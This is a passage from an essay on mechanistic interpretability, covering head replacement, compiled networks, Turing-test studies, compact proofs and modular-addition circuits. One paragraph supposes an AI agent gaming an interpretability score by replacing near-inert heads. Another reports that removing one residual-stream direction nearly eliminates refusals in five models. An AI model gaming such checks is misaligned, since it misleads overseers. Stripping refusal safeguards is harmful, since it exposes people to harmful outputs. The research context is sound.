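Deleting the heads is a better comparison, because some heads do very little. Replacing heads with programs disturbed GPT-2 and Llama-3B less than deleting them did, no matter how many heads Hayes and colleagues replaced. In TinyLlama, replacement and deletion were equally harmful until about a quarter of the heads were affected. On multiple-choice tests, models with deleted heads did almost as well as models with programs until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, had been deleted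 or replaced.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to 30% to 40% of heads. This is too generous, because if a model passes a test equally well without a head, the test can't show that a program has captured what the head does. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first word fragment, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that these heads could be removed with little effect. The stronger evidence comes from the heads that the models did need, where using the programs worked better than deleting the heads.

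The programs also replace only part of what a head does. They determine which positions the head attends to, but the original weights still determine what it copies from them, and the MLPs are unchanged. In the circuit for quotation marks, such a program could locate the opening mark, but the network would still have to identify its type and predict the matching one.

### Trying the methods on a known machine

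Researchers can also test their methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods for analysing brain data to a classic microprocessor. They chose it because engineers know how it works at every level, from its transistors to the overall flow of its logic. They treated running each of three video games as a behaviour of the chip.

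In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time in a simulated processor and checked whether each game still ran. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors performed basic operations that the game depended on, such as parts of addition, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have thought they were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting structure but did not meaningfully describe how the processor handles information. Removing attention heads one at a time could mislead researchers in the same way, since a head that matters for only one task may do something much more general.

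For neural networks, people can create a known answer by starting with a program and working out the weights. The rule "output 1 if a and b differ", for example, needs only two units:

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = p − 2q

If both inputs are 0, p, q and the output are all 0. If only one input is 1, p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 1. If both are 1, p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is 0. An interpretability method that works should show that p counts the ones and that q detects when both inputs are 1. Any other explanation it produces is wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

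Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that converts code into a transformer. Michaud and colleagues describe it as the opposite of MIPS, which converts a network into code. Someone can compile a program with Tracr, give the network to a researcher who has not seen the code, and compare the researcher's account with the original program.

Failure on a compiled network counts heavily against a method, but success is less conclusive because a compiler can give every variable its own place in the activations, whereas training often mixes many variables together. The networks in Michaud and colleagues' study were more realistic because they had learned their tasks through training. But nobody knew in advance which algorithm each network would learn, so a correct program was not proof that MIPS had found the algorithm the network used.

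### How much is left to rebuild

The curve circuit has 50,000 weights and is a small part of an image network. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, has 175 billion weights, 3.5 million times as many. The difference in ability may be even greater. A current language model can write a long program, which requires it to get thousands of things right, including closing a piece of text with the right quotation mark. In the network version of Harnad's hierarchy, the sparse circuits are t1 results, each covering a single simple task. Only the small networks that MIPS analysed had their whole ability rebuilt.

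In 2020, Olah challenged researchers to fully understand one non-trivial neural network, which he said no one had yet done. The hand-made curve detectors, the sparse circuits and the programs for attention heads fall well short of this. Gao and colleagues do not expect their method to explain the most capable models completely. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what kinds of circuit to look for, or concentrating on a narrow but important subject such as deception.

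AI could greatly reduce the labour. If a model had a million circuits and each took a researcher one day, the work would take about 4,000 years at 250 working days a year. Hayes and colleagues obtained 1,664 programs for about $150, or 9 cents each, so a million at the same price would cost $90,000. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the best models now available. Besides writing programs, an AI agent could insert each one, measure what changes and revise the explanation.

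Explanations that take little work to produce are useful only if researchers can tell which ones are right. An agent that tried to replace as many attention heads as possible without lowering a test score could start with the heads that do almost nothing, and so get good results while understanding little of the network. Researchers could help catch this by testing the agent on networks compiled from known programs and checking its explanations against those programs.

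Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability also lacks a good set of basic parts for describing a network's computations, and they hope that sparse circuits will supply one. More pessimistically, they acknowledge that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. AI agents might then produce a program that does everything a language model does but is millions of lines long, with rules as opaque as "replace a with −b + c + 190".

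## Does building a system that has an ability explain the ability?

Someone can reproduce a network's abilities without understanding them. They could write an unreadable program millions of lines long, but copying the weights is much easier. They could also use distillation, in which a training program adjusts a second network until it imitates the first.

Suppose a network that classifies handwritten digits, the teacher, receives a badly written 7 and gives the answer 7 a probability of 70%, the answer 1 a probability of 25% and the other digits the remaining 5%. A second network, the student, receives the same picture, and the training program changes the student's weights so that its ten probabilities move closer to the teacher's. After enough pictures, the student will give the same answer as the teacher on nearly all of them, including many that the teacher gets wrong. The student may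 have fewer layers or a different design, so it need not share any of the teacher's internal mechanisms. The person who runs the training needs only the teacher's outputs and doesn't have to know how the teacher produced them.

A perfect student would match its teacher on every input, which is all the T2/T3 level requires of a network. But the person who trained the student might not understand how either network works.

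### Machines that people mistake for people

Language models are a much larger example of this. Training programs adjusted them to predict human-written text, and some now imitate people well enough to pass a version of Turing's test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The players were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

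Jones and Bergen told some of the language models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

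| Machine | Persona | Length of game | Interrogators who took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
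| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

If interrogators could not tell the players apart, they would choose the machine half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which is better than a pass but means the players were not indistinguishable. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time. In Shannon's terms, each verdict carried about 0.16 bits of information about which player was the machine, not far below the 0.22 bits for ELIZA. The verdicts on Llama with the persona carried only about 0.01 bits. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another in the same contest.

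The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems Turing imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and not intelligence directly.

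Other tests have given mixed results. In a Finnish-language test reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), interrogators made the right final choice in 17 of 36 games, made the wrong one in 16 and made no choice in three. Speech seems harder to imitate, since the human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right about 73% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games where the partner was a machine.

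As with GPT-5's answers about short stories, a program can notice differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which transcript in each pair had the human player. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording. It was right 89% of the time, whereas the original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Harnad could accept this result, because his candidate only has to be indistinguishable to human beings. But an imitation of a network that satisfied human readers could differ from the original in many small ways.

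None of these tests comes close to the lifetime of correspondence that Harnad demands. In *The Annotation Game* (2008), his commentary on Turing's 1950 paper, Harnad already assumed that programs of the day could pass a five-minute party game.

A longer test would make us more confident that a language model has the ability, but it would not tell us how the model does it. Harnad accepts this about ChatGPT, writing that we know roughly how it works, including its huge store of text, its statistics and its training to predict the next word, but don't understand how it can do what it does. He offers only hunches, such as that language at such a scale has regularities that help the model more than anyone expected.

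### Does training count as design?

Harnad's standard rules out some of these cases by requiring that the candidate be man-made, because every test in his hierarchy tests somebody's model of the mind. Harnad argues that researchers who entered a natural candidate they had neither built nor understood would not be testing anything. A cloned human would pass every level, but he excludes clones because their makers would not know how they work. Copying a file of weights is much like cloning, so it fails for the same reason. Students and language models are harder to exclude, because in one sense people did build them.

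Turing expected machines like these. He remarked that the teacher of a learning machine might know little about its insides, and he wanted to admit machines "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors". Harnad replies that such a device would be good enough for artificial intelligence, which he thinks aims only at useful tools, but not for cognitive modelling, which aims to explain how people do what they do.

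The reply makes his standard more demanding, but it may also make it circular. Being able to design a system that has an ability was supposed to show that we understood the ability. If the system counts only when we understand how it works, we need another way to tell whether we do.

Harnad can escape the circle by requiring that the hypothesis come first and guide the design, as with the artificial heart. The developers of a language model also write a training program before the model exists, so the question is how much of an explanation that program contains.

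In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although training leaves it with millions of weights. They argue that such a network is far easier to understand through that code than through its trained weights. On this view, we should look for understanding in the objective (what training rewards), the architecture (how the units connect) and the learning rule (how errors change the weights). They suggest that the same may be true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

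A training program embodies a hypothesis, and a successful run is evidence for it. Developers discovered that a transformer trained to predict a vast amount of text can learn to hold a convincing conversation. This discovery partly answers Harnad's original question about what kind of system could have such an ability. It may also help us predict what a larger network or a different collection of text would produce.

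But the program includes no hypothesis about how the finished network will choose its words. If the hand-made curve detectors had failed to respond to curves, the researchers would have had to revise their account of how such detectors combine simpler shapes. When a training run fails, its developers may conclude that they need more data, more units or a better learning rule, but these conclusions aren't about the steps the finished network takes. Training therefore counts as design when we ask how an ability can arise, but not when we ask how a particular network exercises it.

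Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) object more strongly to explanation by building. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they use the name "makeism" for a set of beliefs that includes the idea that if we remake cognition, we can explain it. They deny that a system is a theory of human thinking just because it behaves like us, and they warn that treating it as one distorts our picture of ourselves. This is a strong argument against treating a trained language model as an explanation. It is much weaker against a model built to test a stated hypothesis, because the model is then an experiment on a theory that already exists. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves want AI to supply models and simulations that help people develop theories.

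Even requiring a written description is not enough, because an engineer could build a perfect replica from a printout of the weights and still have to carry out all the network's arithmetic to find out what it will do with an input. A good explanation should let her find out with less arithmetic, and researchers have found ways to measure how much it saves.

### Shorter proofs

One way to judge an explanation is to check whether it makes it easier to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

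There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove exactly how accurate a network is by running it on every one. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, and it is the only proof available to someone who has nothing but the weights.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. If the input contains one 13 and three 12s, the 13 therefore receives

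1 / (1 + 3/3.4) ≈ 53%

of the attention, slightly more than the three 12s together. The network's answer is 13 as long as the copying works equally well for both numbers and nothing else interferes.

This account allows a much shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, and Gross and colleagues used this to prove that a network that gets certain simple inputs right must also get more complicated ones right. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 7, 30, 12, 20, it is enough to check lists that end in 20 and otherwise contain 30, 20 and at most one of 7 and 12. By checking only simple inputs and reusing many intermediate results, a computer can prove that the network's average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute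 force.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, including these:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simple inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check fewer cases and combine parts carefully | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check fewer cases and combine parts carelessly | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantees are lower than the real accuracy because the proof must hold even if the unexplained parts of the network reduce accuracy as much as they could. So, unlike a circuit's faithfulness score, the guarantees don't depend on what researchers substitute for those parts.

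The last two rows of the table show how much a little extra knowledge can help. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y. When y is 0, the parts are 10 and −10. When y is 1, they are both 0. The margin is always 0, but someone who takes the lowest value of each part separately will get 0 and −10, and conclude that the margin could be as low as −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on y can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for the worst case, and will get the right answer. This trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

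Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers a proof leaves for someone to look up rather than explain. A brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. Checking only the simple inputs reduces this to about 2¹⁴. In general, the proofs that relied on more understanding were shorter.

The guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some of the proofs assumed that the head's preference for larger numbers followed a single simple pattern. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee more for those of the 151 networks that the pattern fitted better. For the kind of proof where this was clearest, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

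*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. It also discusses distillation, where a proof about the student network applies to the teacher only if someone can prove that the two agree. That may be as hard as proving something about the teacher directly.

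But a fair comparison of proofs has to hold either the length or the guarantee fixed, because the shortest proofs in the table guarantee the least. Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs gave them no really new insight into the networks, and that they could not shorten the part that deals with copying. They measured length in arithmetic operations, and a proof that is short by this measure could still be unintelligible to a person.

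The more serious obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could change a result by 1 in either direction. In the worst case, they change it by 100. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and the total will usually be around 10, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. In a network with only one layer, Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention. The worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that researchers may have to give up strict guarantees and estimate what typically happens.

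### Predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, is pursuing that idea. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, with less computation than running it on a sample of inputs would take.

A single unit shows that this is possible. Suppose it has two inputs, which vary independently according to the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The unit multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 4, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The total before the last step also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula then gives the unit's average activation:

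5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Someone who instead averaged the unit's outputs over random inputs would need about 85,000 inputs to reduce the typical error to 0.01.

The calculation is harder for later layers because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly and are no longer independent. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe each layer's activations with quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the units' averages. The second measure how much each unit varies and how far pairs of units vary together. The third and later cumulants, which are all zero for a bell curve, describe departures from it. The method starts with the input's cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them, which gives the average output at the last layer. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes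 more computation.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, each n units wide, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² to bring the typical error down to ε, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². Leaving aside constant factors, their method is about 1,000 times faster for layers of 1,000 units. The proof requires a small enough target error and assumes that the units apply a polynomial to their totals, but the method also worked in experiments with ordinary units that replace negative totals with zero. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it did better than sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

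The advantage grew when Wu and colleagues estimated the chances of rare outputs. If a network does something dangerous for one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong. A calculation from the weights can estimate the probability even if the event never occurs in testing. An earlier ARC study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), tried two approaches on small trained transformers. One extrapolated from the pattern of the network's ordinary scores, and the other searched for inputs that would produce the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

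The 2026 networks were untrained, with random weights. This makes the calculation easier, because the many small random effects in a wide layer tend to combine into something close to a bell curve. Training creates relationships between units that depend on the task, and a method for trained networks would have to account for them. Finding a short description of these relationships is much the same problem that interpretability researchers already face.

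Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network to imitate a random teacher without relying on sampled inputs, a method they call "mechanistic distillation". The training program estimates from the weights how far apart the two networks' outputs are, and adjusts the student to bring them closer. It uses much more information about the teacher's internals than ordinary distillation does, but nobody has to understand that information. For a layer of 256 units, the second cumulants alone fill a table of 65,536 numbers. A computer can use the table to predict the network's average output, but a person who reads it may still not understand how the network works.

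## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

A student network can give the same answers as its teacher without sharing any of the teacher's mechanisms. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that talks like an intelligent person but only looks up its replies. Programmers would store in the machine every possible one-hour conversation in which one speaker sounds sensible. Whenever a judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copy out the next line. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation but differ in that processing.

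Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's use of language, not its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. Whoever is right about what intelligence is, an explanation that attributed the machine's answers to reasoning would be wrong about how it produced them.

Block's machine would need a lookup table too large to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sequences, about as many as atoms in the observable universe. But a table for adding hours on a clock face needs only 144 entries. Behaviour can rule out a table if the system is too small to hold it, or if it gives right answers that nobody could have stored. Some networks seem to switch methods during training. They get all their training examples right long before they can handle new ones, a pattern called grokking. Someone who tested them only on the training examples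 would see no difference between the two stages.

### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, the count starts again after reaching a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could use either of two methods.

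Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, the step w from one number to the next is 30 degrees. The number a becomes the vector (cos wa, sin wa), so 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5).

The clock method, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

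sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 9 + 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), so 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. Attention heads make the multiplication possible because they multiply what they copy by an attention weight.

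The pizza method averages the two vectors instead. The average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle at 210 degrees. This angle is half the sum of the original angles, 270 and 150 degrees, so doubling it gives 420 degrees. That is the same direction as 60 degrees, which again points to 2. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Ordinary units can compute |x| by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

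In the example, the first coordinate of the doubled vector is roughly 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. The same calculation with both input vectors turned by 45 degrees gives a second coordinate of 0.35. Comparing (0.18, 0.35) with the position of each possible answer gives scores of 0.40 for 2, 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1, so the right answer, 2, scores highest by a narrow margin.

The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all average to the centre, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but 0 and 29 come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where consecutive numbers are two places apart, for example, 0 and 29 are neighbours.

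### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both got every sum right. For each network, they calculated the small change to each input vector that would most increase an answer's score. In the pizza method, the best change is the same for both vectors, because only their average matters. In the clock method, the best change to one vector depends on the other. For 9 + 5 = 2, the clock method's best directions are (0, −1) for the first vector and (−0.87, 0.5) for the second, with a cosine similarity of −0.5.

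They also checked whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers. Both 7 + 7 and 9 + 5 make 2, and the clock method gives 2 the same score in both cases. The pizza method gives 2 a lower score for 9 + 5, because the average of the vectors for 9 and 5 has a length of only 0.5, while the average of two identical vectors has a length of 1.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
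|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the best changes to the two inputs | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the right answer's score that remains at a fixed distance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. They concluded that this network used the pizza method and the ordinary network used the clock method.

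The second test used only the networks' output scores. The two networks therefore behaved alike in their answers but not in their scores. A requirement to match a network's whole behaviour rules out more mechanisms if it includes those scores.

### One method or two?

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks use the same method. They studied the total that each hidden unit computes before it replaces negative values with zero. This total is usually close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed angles that the unit has learned. In hundreds of trained networks, with either kind of attention, the two angles were usually almost equal. If they are exactly equal, then

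cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two brackets contain the coordinates of the sum of the input vectors. Such a unit therefore responds to a and b only through that vector sum, which is twice the average that the pizza method uses.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that in both the clock and the pizza networks, a group of related hidden units arranged the inputs in the same filled disc. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

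Their appendix makes this conclusion look too strong. Across many networks, Zhong and colleagues' first test still showed a very strong statistical difference between networks with the two kinds of attention, though some individual networks overlapped. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention also responded partly to a + b itself, which requires something like multiplication. Networks with ordinary attention therefore seem to mostly follow the pizza method, with some multiplication added.

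*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the networks share a method at a more abstract level. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us do modular addition by working with smaller remainders. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour face, we can first divide each by 3, which leaves remainders of 0 and 2, and then by 4, which leaves 1 and 1. The answer must therefore leave a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle gives high scores to several answers, and only the right answer scores well on all the circles. The paper also found that the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours on the face, as its theory predicts.

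They accept that clock and pizza circuits could carry out this procedure in very different ways. So whether two networks use the same method depends on how much detail we include in describing it, as it did for the two merging programs.

Not all networks that learn the task arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. But Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test for circular arrangements to transformers that had learned the task perfectly, and only 34% of those with one layer passed, as did fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

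### Combining shuffles

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so there are 120 ways to shuffle them. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of these 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and proposed instead that each unit helps decide whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular set, such as the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place. Many such units together can identify the answer.

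Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research groups had noticed something true about individual units but had missed how the units fit together. The units' weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. In the simplest case for five cards, there are five vectors, and a complete circuit needs a unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. This also explained why networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The family learned less often needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 units.

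To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. They trained 100 networks, whose average accuracy was almost perfect. The proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. Those based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was also incomplete, because it left out how the units multiply the matrices.

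Wu and colleagues' explanation also yielded no guarantee for about half of the networks. They inspected these and found that many actually departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. So networks with the same design and training, and nearly the same accuracy, had learned different circuits.

A failed proof doesn't decisively refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may make the guarantee weaker than necessary. But interventions had given weaker evidence than they seemed to. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked as Stander and colleagues described, and the results still seemed to support that description.

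### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Researchers may also find many explanations for a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to work out whether its two inputs differ (XOR). The network was small enough for a computer to search for every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 descriptions consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

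Méloux and colleagues also started with procedures for computing XOR and looked for them in the network. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. The researchers tested two such procedures on the network with interchange interventions. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network's units.

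Many of the 45,543 explanations probably passed because the tests were lenient. A circuit only had to compute XOR on its own, so it would count even if the whole network didn't rely on it. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect some of these circuits. But the 159 matches passed a causal test, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

The problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

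### The same picture, drawn differently

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Some had evolved through an open-ended search, and others had learned to draw the same pictures through ordinary training. Each hidden unit's activation can be shown as an image, so the researchers could see how a network built up its picture. The outputs were the same, but the evolved networks were much better organised inside.

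Kumar and colleagues call the internals of the trained networks fractured, because separate mechanisms do a job that one could do, and entangled, because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. For example, two networks might draw the same symmetrical face, one with a shared mechanism for both eyes and the other with a separate mechanism for each. Changing the shared mechanism might close both eyes, while changing one of the separate ones might close one eye and bend the mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such flaws are largely invisible if we look only at how a network handles its usual data.

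A similar problem affects simplified copies of networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2024) simplified the internal states of transformers trained on tasks such as matching brackets. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but diverge from them on new kinds. Flanagan's program, which copies the numbers 1 to 5 but turns 6 into 126, shows how this can happen. A simplified model may keep what the network uses for the tested inputs but lose what it uses for others.

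### Does matching more behaviour leave fewer mechanisms?

Harnad expects fewer alternative mechanisms to remain as a model has to match more of a system's ability, which would explain examples like these. XOR has only four possible inputs, so we should expect many mechanisms to be able to compute it.

Méloux and colleagues' experiments give him some support. They trained small networks to compute between one and six logical operations at once. The number of valid explanations fell as they added operations, up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. But when they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. A language model performs far more tasks and has far more units than these networks, so we can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

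They aren't a direct test of Harnad's claim either. His claim was about how many mechanisms could produce an ability, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of existing networks. A better test would be to train many networks on one task and many others on several tasks, and see which group varied more inside.

The networks that combine shuffles are closer to what Harnad had in mind. They are much simpler than a person, but combining shuffles is all they can do, so getting every answer right reproduces their whole ability at the level of answers. Their circuits still differed, which doesn't contradict Harnad, because he never said that matching behaviour would leave only one possible mechanism.

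Even networks that produce every output with exactly the same probability may work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks of four units that behave partly at random. In the first, each unit reads the other three. In the second, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each result with exactly the same probability, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even if the recording is wrong 10% of the time.

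### Evidence from language models

He and colleagues also looked for differences in real language models, using the task in which a model must name the person John gave a drink to. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, testing each set with interchange interventions at the last word of the sentence. The rest of the model ran normally, so the sets were much smaller than Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads.

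GPT-2 small needed three heads to switch the answer more than 90% of the time. Five models with the same design, trained by another group from different random starting points, needed two each. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five still needed two heads and others needed three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate at the task.

They then studied seven newer models, the largest with 7.6 billion weights. Three models from one family could name a country's capital at least 99.9% of the time. The one with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger one each needed exactly three. The researchers searched every head and every pair of heads to rule out smaller sets. Their results come from a statistical test that limits the chance of a false claim.

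But the number of heads is only a rough guide to mechanism, because two models could follow the same procedure and divide the work differently among their heads. A small change can also alter the number by pushing a set of heads across the threshold. In one model, it went from two to three and back again during the second half of training. The results show that equally accurate models can distribute a task differently, but not that they use different algorithms.

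Some of He and colleagues' other results suggest that models have mechanisms in common. Five models refused most of the harmful requests, at rates between 65% and 91%. Removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced the rate to at most 1.4% in all five.

Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations are becoming more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Larger models are more alike in which things they represent as similar. If this continues, what researchers learn about one large model may help them understand another.

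Two networks can arrange information in the same way and still use it differently. The clock and pizza methods start from the same circle of numbers and differ only in whether they multiply or average. Someone comparing only the circles would count the two methods as identical.

### Comparing the insides as well

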